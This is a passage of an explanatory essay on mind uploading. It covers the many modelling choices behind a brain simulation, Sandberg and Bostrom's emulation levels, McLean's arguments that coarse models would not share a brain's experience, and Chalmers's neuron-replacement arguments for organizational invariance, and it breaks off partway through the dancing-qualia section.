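# The choice of model and the consciousness of a simulated brain

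## What must be chosen to simulate a brain

Whole brain emulation, better known as mind uploading, is the proposal to scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run the model so that it behaves as the original brain would. Nobody has done this for a human or a mouse. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found meaningful progress only in small animals such as the roundworm, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish. By then, the largest piece of human brain that anyone had imaged finely enough to see its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, measured about one cubic millimetre.

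People have long disagreed about whether such a model would be conscious once running. A modeller can represent the same brain in an enormous number of ways, though people often argue as if there were only one simulation of it, which either has experiences or lacks them. One argument holds that most of these representations would not produce a conscious mind, so a conscious copy depends on choosing the right one. Others hold that any sufficiently faithful model would be conscious, or that no model would be if it runs on a conventional computer. These positions are hard to judge without some idea of what a modeller has to decide.

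"Conscious" here means phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is "something it is like" to be the system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. A machine might conceivably be clever and talk fluently about feelings without experiencing anything.

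Many people who think a computer could be conscious accept computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the machine is made of. Campero and colleagues distinguish two readings of "the right computation". On the first, consciousness depends only on the function a system computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. On the second, it also depends on the method. For example, bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the halves and joins them, but both produce the same sorted list. If consciousness depends on the method, two programs that always give the same answers could differ in whether they are conscious, and a functionalist can consistently believe this.

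### Simulation and emulation

A model of a brain is a set of variables, with rules for changing them, built to reproduce some of what the brain does. A simulation is any run of a model on a physical machine, whatever the model leaves out. An emulation is a simulation that also reproduces the brain's internal causal steps at a stated grain. The grain is the level of detail, which can range from whole brain regions down to molecules. An upload is an emulation made from a scan of a particular person's brain in order to continue or copy that person.

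Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, put the distinction in mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. The brain then follows

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f turns each state into the next and g turns the state into behaviour. A computer has its own state X, its own update rule F and its own output rule G. It simulates the brain, in their narrower sense of the word, if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, once one has relabelled the states one for one. The extra condition excludes a program whose inner workings are nothing like the brain's and whose output rule makes up the difference.

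Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the gap with a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none.

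Whether a machine counts as an emulation of a brain depends on the level of detail considered. A network that tracks the average activity of groups of neurons might reproduce every causal step at the level of groups but none at the level of ion channels. The claim that a machine "emulates the brain" is therefore incomplete without specifying that level, and it can be true of very different machines.

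### From brain to running program

A modeller must first decide whether to include only the cortex or also the cerebellum, brain stem and spinal cord, and whether to simulate only neurons or also the glial cells around them and the hormones that reach them through the blood. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it contains at least 90 per cent of the neurons, so a model of a human brain, which has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, could omit up to ten billion. The modeller must also decide how much of the body to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain and some parts of the body are enough to produce accurate behaviour. They distinguish an adequate simulated body, which supplies enough signals for the brain model to function, from a convincing one, which feels nearly or wholly like the original. An upload with only an adequate body might reason normally but feel very strange.

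The next choice is the grain. A coarse grain is safe only where there is scale separation, meaning that large-scale behaviour is insensitive to small-scale details. One can predict how the modes of a laser grow and decay without following its atoms, but there is no such shortcut for a turbulent fluid. Nobody yet knows at what grain, if any, the brain has scale separation, and the answer might differ for behaviour and experience. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's worry that experience might depend on the specific hardware of neurons, in which case a copy would need a grain finer than the neuron. A modeller can also mix grains, with detailed cells in one region and crude ones in another.

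The choice of grain limits which variables a modeller can use but still leaves several options. A modeller who decides to represent synapses may give each one a single number for its strength, a handful of numbers, or the concentrations of some of the roughly 200 chemical species involved in strengthening and weakening it. The modeller must then choose equations for these variables, and more than one set is possible. For chemical concentrations, modellers usually choose the law of mass action, which assumes that molecules diffuse freely and collide at random. Inside a crowded cell, molecules often do neither, so some modellers adjust the equations.

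Anyone simulating a brain must set the constants in the model's equations. One database of cortical cells lists 135 electrical, 234 geometrical and 51 genetic properties for neurons alone. A structural scan does not supply all such properties. For instance, "silent" synapses lack a receptor that active synapses have, but the two look the same in an electron micrograph. Recordings of living activity help only partly because, as Sandberg and Bostrom note, different sets of ion-channel strengths can produce the same activity in a cell. Two models may therefore fit all the recordings but differ in what happens inside the cell.

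A digital computer simulates time in steps, so the modeller must also choose the length of each step and a numerical method for calculating the brain's next state. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest steps shorter than about 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds to capture the timing of spikes, the electrical pulses by which neurons signal, and steps of 0.0001 to 0.01 milliseconds if individual ion channels and enzymes matter.

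A modeller must choose how to handle noise, because the smallest compartments of a synapse hold so few molecules that chance alone changes how the compartments behave. The modeller can ignore this, add random numbers of about the right size, or track the molecules. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between a model and a brain grow, and no model will match a given brain moment by moment for long. Sandberg and Bostrom accept a weaker standard, which requires the model's errors to stay below the brain's own noise level, so that the model does something the brain might have done.

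The choices so far concern mathematics, and many different programs can carry out the same mathematics. Some advance the whole network one tick at a time, while others keep a queue of coming spikes and jump to the next one. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a network of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, using a program that recomputed each connection whenever it was needed instead of storing the wiring. One second of simulated activity took 50 days. A program that kept the same wiring in memory could compute the same spikes, but the physical events inside the machine would be quite different.

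The last choice is the hardware. One processor can update the neurons in turn, or thousands can work in parallel, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe a shift in the field from specialised supercomputers to graphics processors. The relation between a physical system and the computation it carries out is called implementation. On the usual definition of an algorithm, a machine's speed and parallelism do not affect which algorithm it implements, but Campero and colleagues include timing, parallelism and synchrony among the features that might matter for consciousness.

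### One neuron, three models

A single nerve cell, or neuron, is enough to show the effects of these choices. It has a voltage across its membrane. Input from other cells raises or lowers this voltage, and the neuron produces a spike when the voltage rises far enough.

The crudest common model drops the spikes and keeps only how often they come. The cell becomes a number r, its firing rate, which depends on the rates of the cells that feed it:

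r = φ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …).

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rates of the input cells, w₁, w₂ and so on are the strengths of their connections, and φ is a curve that converts total input into output. The model leaves out the timing of spikes. Ten spikes spread evenly over a second give the same rate as ten spikes in one burst within that second, although some real synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two cells fired first, with a precision of under five milliseconds. Often one unit stands for a whole population of similar neurons, so the model doesn't represent individual cells either. Models with these simplifications can still produce behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simZFish, a model of a young zebrafish that uses such units. It kept a physical robot in place in moving water by sight alone.

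The leaky integrate-and-fire model restores the spikes. Its voltage V obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R·I(t),

and whenever V reaches a threshold θ the model records a spike and resets V, in the simplest version to E. The left side is the rate at which the voltage changes, multiplied by the time constant τ, which sets how sluggish the membrane is. E is the resting voltage, and the term −(V − E) is the leak that pulls the cell back towards rest. I(t) is the incoming current at time t and R is the membrane's resistance, so R·I is how far a steady current would eventually lift the voltage if there were no threshold.

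Even technical details such as the time step and the noise affect when a model cell fires. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, E is −70 millivolts, θ is −50 millivolts, and a steady current gives R·I = 30 millivolts. The voltage climbs from rest to threshold in 20 × ln(30/10), or about 22 milliseconds, so the cell fires about 45 times a second. The simplest numerical method multiplies the present rate of change by the length of the time step. With steps of one millisecond, it gives the same answer. With steps of five milliseconds, the voltage reaches threshold after 20 milliseconds and the cell fires 50 times a second, purely because of the longer step. If the input is lowered to R·I = 19 millivolts, the voltage levels off one millivolt below threshold and the cell never fires, but adding a little random noise would make it fire occasionally.

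The integrate-and-fire unit still says nothing about how a spike comes about. It applies a rule, "at the threshold, reset", in the place where a real cell has a physical process. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described that process in 1952 with the equation

C dV/dt = I − g_Na·m³h·(V − E_Na) − g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) − g_L·(V − E_L).

C is the capacitance of the membrane, its ability to hold charge. I is the current that enters from outside, and the other three terms are the sodium (Na), potassium (K) and general leak (L) currents through the membrane. Each g is the maximum conductance of its pathway, and each E is the voltage at which the current through that pathway reverses. The gating variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels are open. Each has its own equation, in which the rates of opening and closing depend on V. Sodium channels open as V rises, which drives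 V higher still. Then they shut, potassium channels open, and V falls back. The equations produce this spike without an explicit threshold rule.

Even this model, in its basic form, treats the cell as one point with the same voltage everywhere, although real neurons have branches that seem to do some computing of their own. It also averages over the individual ion channels, holds the ion concentrations fixed, and leaves out proteins and genes. Dividing the cell into small compartments restores its shape, but Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation.

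They also reproduce a comparison by Izhikevich of how many kinds of biological firing behaviour each model can achieve and how many arithmetic operations it needs per millisecond of simulated time. The integrate-and-fire unit achieves 3 kinds with 5 operations, and the Hodgkin–Huxley cell 19 with 1,200. Izhikevich's own model achieves 21 with 13 operations, though its variables do not represent the real biophysics of the membrane. It is probably the better choice for anyone who cares only about firing patterns. But the comparison doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the simulated brain would feel anything, because it covers only spikes.

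### The eleven levels of 2008

The firing-rate unit, the integrate-and-fire unit and the Hodgkin–Huxley cell are at consecutive levels of detail in a scale that Sandberg and Bostrom adapted from a scheme by John Fiala, who took part in their workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds finer detail.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
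| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as modules, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes, firing properties and changing synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and ion concentrations |
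| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

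The roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time rise steeply with the level of simulation: 10¹⁵ operations per second at level 3, 10¹⁸ at level 4, 10²² at level 5 and 10⁴³ at level 10. If the supercomputer trends of the day continued, a million dollars would buy enough for level 4 by 2019, level 5 by 2033 and level 10 by 2111. These figures are now of historical interest, and even at the time the roadmap called the inputs order-of-magnitude guesses and "quite debatable". Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between processors as the main hardware limits for brains of mammalian size, and the shortage of data as a more basic limit than either.

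An informal poll at the 2007 workshop produced a rough consensus that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two participants thought higher-level models might be enough, and two others suspected that elements of levels 8 or 9 would be necessary, at least at first. The workshop set aside the theory of mind, so the poll was not expert opinion on which level consciousness requires. The roadmap explicitly leaves its own criteria for consciousness and personal identity unexamined, and the 2025 report also leaves consciousness out. The engineering literature is about which details a model needs to act like a brain, and a separate argument is needed to conclude that such a model would have experiences.

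### How the choices multiply

The model space of a brain is the set of all the models of it under consideration. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven dimensions: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of the neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail of each neuron, neuromodulation (the slower chemical signals that alter how circuits behave) and resolution in time. Their table has four grades for every dimension except the detail of each neuron, which has three, so the model space contains 4⁶ × 3, or 12,288, combinations. If there are also three numerical methods, three treatments of noise, three ways of organising the program and three kinds of hardware to choose from, the total is 995,328.

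This assumes one setting for the whole brain. If the modeller divides the brain into 100 regions and may use any of the three neuron models above in each, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Parameters allow far more combinations. If a scan leaves the strength of each of 10¹⁵ synapses uncertain between two values, the number of possible settings is 2 raised to the power 10¹⁵, which has about 300 trillion digits.

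The options are not really independent. A microsecond time step is wasted on a firing-rate unit, and many combinations would never produce anything like a working brain. Many others differ so slightly that one might hesitate to call them different models. A huge total also doesn't determine what share of the models has any given property. That requires a measure, a rule that assigns sizes or weights to sets of models, and without one "most models" has no definite meaning. The multiplication does show that "a simulation of this brain" covers a vast and varied collection of models.

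### Three ways an upload could fail

Even if someone has made every choice, and the upload runs and talks like the person whose brain was scanned, it could still fall short in three ways.

One of the success criteria Sandberg and Bostrom describe is that an upload can fill a person's social role. In the limiting case, people who know the person cannot tell the upload's answers from the person's. They list separately the criterion that the upload has subjective mental states of the same kind as the original brain would have had. An upload could conceivably convince friends and relatives yet have no experience.

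Or it might have a different kind of experience. The roadmap says that an emulation whose synapses never changed would probably be a severely confused mind, unable to form lasting memories; that defect would soon show. A model that left out some chemical signal might, for all anyone knows, have duller pleasures or constant background distress, and some such differences might never affect behaviour. Chomanski describes the resulting ethical concern that researchers may be unable to tell when a being they have made becomes conscious, or what sort of consciousness it has, and so may cause suffering without noticing.

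Finally, a simulation might have the right kind of experience but be someone else. A model that uses typical human wiring instead of one person's particular wiring could have a human kind of experience but none of that person's memories. Even if it had every memory, it could still be asked whether the upload continues the person or is a new individual who resembles them. Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as a separate criterion, and they suggest that an exact material duplicate of the brain might not meet it, though it would appear to meet all the others.

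These failures can occur separately. The language model with the diary preserves something of a particular person's manner, but the diary gives no reason to think the model has that person's experience. The model with typical wiring might feel a great deal without being a simulation of any particular person.

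## The argument that most models of a brain would not be conscious

An upload could talk just like the original person and feel nothing. Some writers suspect that this is the likely outcome, because a modeller has so many ways to go wrong. No single author appears to have stated the argument for this suspicion in full, but several have defended parts of it. Put together, the parts run as follows:

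1. A modeller can represent any one brain by a vast number of different models.
2. These models differ in properties that may matter to consciousness, such as their grain, their algorithm and the physical events inside the machine.
3. A model is conscious only if it has particular properties of this kind.
4. A model can match the brain's behaviour without having those properties.
5. Therefore most models of the brain would not be conscious, and a model that behaves perfectly may be among the failures.
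6. Therefore an upload whose makers do not know the right choice would probably not be conscious.

Neither conclusion follows from the premises alone. Line 5 follows only if the right properties are rare, and a large number of possible models does not make them rare. Engineers can design a bridge in countless ways, for example, and a great many of those bridges would stand up. Line 6 follows only if the makers have no better guide than chance. Premise 4 rules out only behaviour as a guide. In practice the makers would also work from a scan and from what neuroscientists have learned, which might lead them to a conscious model even if such models are rare.

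### Who holds the premises

Premise 1 comes from the engineering literature, and nobody seriously disputes it. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven dimensions, which already allow 12,288 combinations.

An early version of premise 2 appeared in 2009 on a blog of The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society. According to the post, anyone who hopes to emulate a mind has to say what the mind's program is, what instruction set the program uses, which structure in the brain serves as the hardware, and which physical properties a simulation can leave out. The post was responding to a claim that researchers had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. They had represented neurons only by their electrical spikes and had not justified omitting everything else. The post objected that nobody knew whether the omitted details would cancel out as noise or add up to wildly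 different behaviour. Knowing the wiring, at least, is not enough. In a profile by MIT's McGovern Institute, the doctoral student Davy Deng points out that the complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* is well established, but nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity.

*The New Atlantis* was mostly about what a brain does. *Implementational considerations for digital consciousness* applies the same idea to experience. Experts are unlikely to agree on one theory of consciousness, and on some plausible theories, consciousness depends on how a machine carries out its computation. These details should therefore affect how confident anyone is that a given computer could be conscious. Functionalists, too, can accept premise 2 if they think consciousness depends on the method of a computation and not only on its results.

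For premise 3, the blog Conscious Entities (2014) gives the example of a trip to Paris. A simulation can get the route right without anyone going anywhere, because the traveller's physical location matters to a visit but not to a description of the route. Consciousness might resemble the description or the visit. The blog concludes that we need to know how consciousness works before we can tell whether a simulation has the right properties, which gives no reason to think that those properties are rare. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose go further and claim that physical properties are essential. A commenter on *Time panpsychism and substrate independence* argues that each stage of abstraction loses something. A computational simulation of a brain loses the brain's physics, and a simulation of behaviour alone also loses the facts about what the computation would have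 done in other circumstances.

Euan McLean (2024), in *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, defends premise 4 with a point from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Someone who doubts that a person made of silicon chips would be conscious has no reason to be persuaded by that person's claim to be conscious, because the doubter expects the same claim either way. A commenter on *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?* rejects the premise outright, giving no weight to the suggestion that an emulation might behave just like a human without being conscious. The commenter describes this as a moral intuition. It may be a sensible rule for how to treat emulations, but it doesn't settle whether they have experiences.

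### One model, a few models or some choices

The strongest version of the argument holds that exactly one model of a given brain would be conscious. It requires an extreme form of premise 3, in which every choice matters, including the time step and the rounding of numbers. Given premise 1, 12,287 of the 12,288 models would then not be conscious. This version is very hard to believe. A commenter on Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* observes that the brains of humans and other apparently conscious animals are noisy and differ substantially from one another, so exact duplication seems unnecessary. A single person's brain also changes from morning to evening, so if only one exact structure could be conscious, nobody would stay conscious for long.

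A more moderate version holds that only a small family of models would be conscious, which allows for noise and for differences between people. The claim that "most models would fail" usually amounts to this version. It depends on premises 1 and 3, the further claim that the right properties are rare, and a measure by which the family counts as small.

The most modest version of the argument holds only that some choices matter, so that two models could behave alike but differ in whether they are conscious. It needs premises 3 and 4, but it does not require that there be a vast number of models or that conscious ones be rare. It does not show that most models lack consciousness, though it could still be a problem for an upload. Suppose that ten yes-or-no choices matter and that a model is conscious only if its makers get all ten right. If they guess each time, their chance of success is one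 in 1,024. If they have an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each choice right, they succeed about 60 per cent of the time. The risk therefore depends on how many choices matter and how much the makers know about each.

### McLean's case against coarse-grained models

The fullest case for something like premise 3 is a sequence of posts that McLean wrote for LessWrong, a discussion forum. He takes computational functionalism in a form he quotes from Piccinini (2010), in *The Mind as Neural Software?*, that the mind is the software of the brain. (Piccinini's own aim was to state the view clearly enough to see what evidence would bear on it, and he did not try to judge whether it is plausible.)

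The opening post, *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, separates two claims. Theoretical computational functionalism is the claim that a computer simulation of a brain's physics, perfect down to the atoms, would cause the same conscious experience as the brain. Practical computational functionalism is the claim that a much coarser simulation would also do so, on a computer that fits on the surface of the Earth and runs in real time. Someone could accept the theoretical claim and still think that every model anyone will ever run leaves out too much detail to cause the same experience.

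In *Is the mind a program?* (2024), McLean argues against the practical claim. He grants that the physics of the brain fixes every detail of experience, and asks whether some level of description above the physics could serve as the mind's software. That description would have to be simple enough for a computer on Earth to run. It would also have to be causally closed, meaning that the present state at that level is enough to predict the next one without finer details. Finally, it would have to encode the experience, so that someone who fully understood how brain states go with experiences could read the experience off the description.

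McLean's formal definition of a simulation makes the second condition precise. Let s₁ be the complete physical state of the brain at one time and s₂ its state a little later. Let a be the abstraction, a rule that turns a complete state into a shorter description, such as a list of the neurons now firing. A program P simulates the brain at this level if

P(a(s₁)) = a(s₂)

for every starting state. It follows that two brain states with the same short description must lead to later states that also share a description. Suppose that the same neurons are firing in two brains, that the brains contain different amounts of some neurotransmitter, and that different neurons fire next as a result. P receives the same input in both cases and gives the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one of the brains. A list of firing neurons would then not be causally closed.

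Meeting one condition makes it harder to meet the others. A model of neurons and their firing is simple enough, at around 10¹⁵ parameters. But McLean cites Cao (2022), who describes how firing also depends on chemistry, including ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. A modeller who adds ATP must then add whatever affects ATP, and the model soon becomes too complex to run. McLean concludes that probably no level of description meets all three conditions well, although he treats each as a matter of degree.

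If McLean is right, practical simulations would not have the *same* experience as the brain. A commenter objected that this is very different from having no experience, and McLean replied that he was arguing only about sameness. In the sequel, he again says that his arguments bear much less on whether a simulation would have a similar experience, or any experience. Yet he also reports that his confidence in computational functionalism fell from about 80 per cent to about 30 per cent, and he warns of a future full of simulations that people wrongly believe to be conscious.

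McLean's argument relies on his definition of computational functionalism, which requires the program to determine every aspect of the experience. By that definition, the view is false if the hardware makes any difference to what an experience is like. But a program might still be enough for having experiences of some kind, even if the hardware influenced their quality. The failure of computational functionalism also would not show that simulations lack consciousness. McLean says it would be a fallacy to infer from that failure that AI cannot be conscious, but he makes much the same inference about uploads when he writes that coarse simulations "will not be conscious" if the view is wrong.

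### What evolution had reason to build

McLean also sees no evolutionary reason for a brain to have a separate level of software. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on many different machines. A brain never has to download anything and runs only one program, the mind. McLean counts learning as new input to that program, much as a web browser remains the same program whichever site it displays. Separation also uses more energy. Neuromorphic computers, whose hardware is more closely fitted to their software, can be 10,000 times as energy-efficient as ordinary processors.

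His other reason is that evolution builds new mechanisms using whatever is already in place, which produces a tangle that the philosopher William Wimsatt calls generative entrenchment. McLean compares two programmers. Alice writes each new feature as a separate module. Bob, who has a deadline, inserts lines wherever they work, until all the parts of his code depend on one another. Natural selection cannot plan ahead, so what it produces should resemble Bob's code.

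The comparison proves less than it seems to, because Bob's code, though a mess, is still a program that anyone can copy to another machine. McLean notes that in a closer parallel Bob would also build the hardware and tangle it up with the software. Even so, natural selection favored protecting the mind from small physical disturbances, since an animal has to keep functioning when its temperature or blood chemistry shifts. A commenter on McLean's sequel points out that people stay conscious over a fairly large range of pH, and that removing one hemisphere of the brain often does not even lead to cognitive decline. This tolerance is evidence against the idea that consciousness depends on getting an enormous number of fine details exactly right, though it does not show that the brain has a clean layer of software.

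### Must an algorithm be causally closed?

The longest exchange in the comments on the sequel is about causal closure. One commenter calls the requirement absurd because algorithms can have inputs. Merge sort needs a list from outside, and some algorithms, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, even need random inputs. That method estimates a quantity from many random samples. If a computer outdoors ran it with random numbers from a wind gauge, reproducing that exact run would require simulating the atmosphere. But the computer would clearly be running the algorithm, and the wind would not be part of it. Thermal noise likewise affects a person's train of thought, as does the Milky Way when the person looks at it, but the commenter sees no reason to include either in a model of the mind.

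McLean answered that he had meant to allow inputs as long as they come through a narrow channel, and he edited the post to make this clear. He was worried about influences from below that carry a pattern, not about random disturbances. As a test, he suggested that a detail is harmless if the model still works when one replaces the detail with its average. The commenter offered a Monte Carlo calculation as a counterexample. If the correct answer is 8.00, a run might give 7.98 with one set of random numbers and 8.01 with another. Replacing all the random numbers between 0 and 1 with their average, 0.5, might give 942.

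McLean accepted the counterexample and replaced his test with three cases. Suppose the temperature in a brain varies between 38 and 39 degrees. In the first case, a model of the brain works with the temperature fixed at 38.5. In the second, the model needs the temperature to vary, but a random number generator can supply the variation. McLean would now call the model causally closed with respect to temperature in both of these cases. In the third, the mind relies on systematic patterns in how heat moves through the brain, and the model fails unless it simulates them. The new test requires less than the old one, because the short description has to determine only the odds of each possible next state, and the omitted details can have any effect that a random number generator could reproduce.

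Even a patterned influence might be unimportant. Another participant proposed replacing causal closure with "abstraction adequacy", which requires a description to capture all the relevant features. The first commenter welcomed the idea and gave the example of a person with a stray connection between the neurons for "banana" and those for "Red Army". Every five years or so, the connection makes the person think of the Red Army shortly after thinking of bananas. It isn't random, so a model without it is not strictly closed, but a surgeon could remove it and the person would still be the same, and the commenter would still call the model adequate. Adequacy is a more sensible requirement than closure, but it leaves open which features are relevant. A modeller can find out which features matter for behaviour by leaving them out and watching what happens, but finding out which matter for experience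 would require a theory of consciousness, which nobody has.

### Mechanisms that could matter

Whether finer mechanisms do patterned work that a model of firing neurons would miss is a question of fact. McLean lists many candidates, but commenters on *Is the mind a program?* object that a mechanism that could matter may not actually matter. One suggests that a model without ATP might lack only a source of error, or might get a few firings wrong without affecting what the brain computes, because the brain has so much redundancy. This commenter wants evidence that something other than neuron firing plays a *major* computational role.

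McLean replies that although each candidate mechanism is doubtful, there are so many that at least one probably matters. If there were 20 independent candidates, each with a 5 per cent chance of mattering, the chance that at least one matters would be 64 per cent. But the candidates are probably not independent. For example, if the brain has evolved to average out small disturbances, most of them would be irrelevant for that same reason. A modeller who learned that some mechanism matters could also add it to the model. Another commenter points out that McLean must therefore also show that the mechanisms that matter take a lot of computing power to simulate. He answers that simulating each one requires simulating the mechanisms that influence it, and so on down to the physics. That answer was stronger when he required strict causal closure. If random numbers can stand in for unpatterned influences,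 the chain may end after a step or two.

The same commenter would accept a simulation that differed from the original person no more than that person, when badly short of sleep, differs from their usual self, and thinks such a simulation would be feasible and conscious. Another, who reports 23 years in computational neuroscience, thinks a model far coarser than a molecular one would have a similar experience. These informed opinions show that the choice of model depends heavily on whether one demands the same experience or only a similar one.

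### What is left of the premises

None of this is a reason to doubt how many models there are. Premise 2 also stands, because it is only the claim that some differences may matter, which will remain true until there is a settled theory of consciousness.

Premise 3 is much less secure. McLean's case gives some reason to think that a model of spikes alone would get the details of a person's experience wrong, but little reason to think that the model would have no experience. It is also unclear what consciousness requires. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, notes that it is unclear even what a close link between consciousness and biology would be. On some views the requirements are modest. Schwitzgebel, in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, considers a system whose parts do the abstract causal equivalent of our most important cognitive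 functions, such as dividing the visual world into objects and storing long-term memories. He calls this "probably close enough, even if the details differ". If so, a great many models would qualify.

Premise 4 is hard to deny logically, but it concerns only behaviour, and the makers of an emulation also try to match the brain's internal steps. To apply to emulations, the argument needs the stronger premise that a model can match those steps at the chosen grain and still lack what consciousness requires. McLean's evidence gives this premise little support, because nearly all of it concerns causal closure. If a model leaves out something that systematically affects neurons, its neurons will eventually fire differently from real ones, and its makers could in principle detect and correct the discrepancy. A more serious omission would be a property that shapes experience but does not affect which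 neurons fire. A model without it could meet McLean's first two conditions and fail the third, and no recording of neural activity would reveal the failure.

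## The view that any sufficiently faithful model would be conscious

The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that two systems that work alike in enough detail have exactly the same experiences, whatever they are made of. On this view, a change to a brain that leaves its workings the same cannot alter what its owner feels. If he is right, a modeller's main task is to include enough detail, and most other choices don't matter after that.

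### Organizational invariance

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, calls this view the principle of organizational invariance. Under this principle, any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. A specification of a functional organization gives the number of components, the possible states of each, the rules by which each component's next state depends on the present states of all the components and on outside inputs, and how the outputs depend on those states. It leaves open what the components are.

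In a simple system of two cells, each cell is either firing or silent. Cell A fires if a light was on a moment earlier, and cell B fires if A fired a moment earlier and B did not. Two water valves that opened and closed by the same rules would have the same functional organization. Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs if they share their organization and are in corresponding states. He adds the second condition because a person's sleeping twin might have the same organization but would not share the person's experiences.

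A brain has many functional organizations, because one can divide it into two hemispheres, billions of neurons or a vastly larger number of molecules. Chalmers considers a division fine enough if the resulting organization determines every way the system is disposed to behave. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough and a coarser level might be too.

The principle is a claim about the actual laws of nature. Chalmers accepts that one can coherently imagine an isomorph with no experience, but he denies that one could exist under those laws. Many people find the principle hard to believe. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could have the functional organization of a brain if it were suitably organized, and Searle made the same point with water pipes. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for 10¹¹ neurons to produce experience, yet they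 do. Since intuition doesn't settle the matter, he turns to what would happen to someone whose neurons were replaced one at a time.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Others had used this idea before him. Searle had claimed that a brain simulator, a machine in which non-biological hardware plays the role of every neuron, would copy the brain's pattern of firing but not its power to produce mental states. Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, replies by imagining that a homunculus, a tiny person, takes over the role of one of the neurons of a man called Fred. It is hard to believe that this substitution affects Fred's mind. But if it is repeated for every neuron, Fred ends up with a brain simulator of the kind that Searle dismissed. Searle must then explain when Fred's conscious states disappeared and what Fred was like while they were disappearing.

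Stated this briefly, the argument resembles the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to make it stop being a heap. Chalmers avoids the puzzle by allowing that consciousness might come in degrees and arguing that the intermediate cases are impossible for a separate reason.

Chalmers begins by supposing that his opponents are right and that Robot, his silicon isomorph, has no experience. He then imagines a series of systems between himself and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. Transducers convert the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip calculates the neuron's response, and the result goes back out in electrical and chemical form. In the second, a chip also replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can communicate digitally. The silicon region grows until no neurons remain. If glial cells do something relevant,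 chips replace them too. The functional organization stays the same throughout, so the person's behaviour does too.

Somewhere in this series, experience must end, either suddenly or gradually. If it ended suddenly, replacing one neuron would abolish a whole field of experience, and someone could turn that field on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, adds that one could also replace the critical neuron piece by piece, so the loss might depend on one tiny component. No known fundamental law contains a jump of this kind. Small causes have large effects in some physical systems, but the effects still pass through intermediate values.

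If experience ended gradually, someone like Joe would exist halfway along the series. Joe is at a basketball game. Where the original person would see bright red and yellow uniforms, hear a roaring crowd and have a throbbing headache, Joe sees faded pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. His qualia, the felt qualities of experience, have faded, hence the term "fading qualia". But Joe still talks about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, and if beliefs depend on how a brain functions, he believes what he says. He is awake and rational but wrong about nearly everything he feels. People do lose experience gradually when they fall asleep, but they lose abilities at the same time. Chalmers finds Joe's condition so implausible that he rejects the supposition that led to it and concludes that Robot is conscious.

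Searle suggested that the person might notice the loss. He imagines a patient who wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers objects that no part of the system could produce this horrified thought. The remaining neurons behave as they would if the person were enjoying the game, and the chips do what the lost neurons would have done.

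### Dancing qualia

The fading argument shows at most that an isomorph has vivid experience of some kind. A silicon isomorph might still see blue where the original person sees red. The systems between them could see intermediate colours without being wrong about how vivid their experience was or how many shades it contained.

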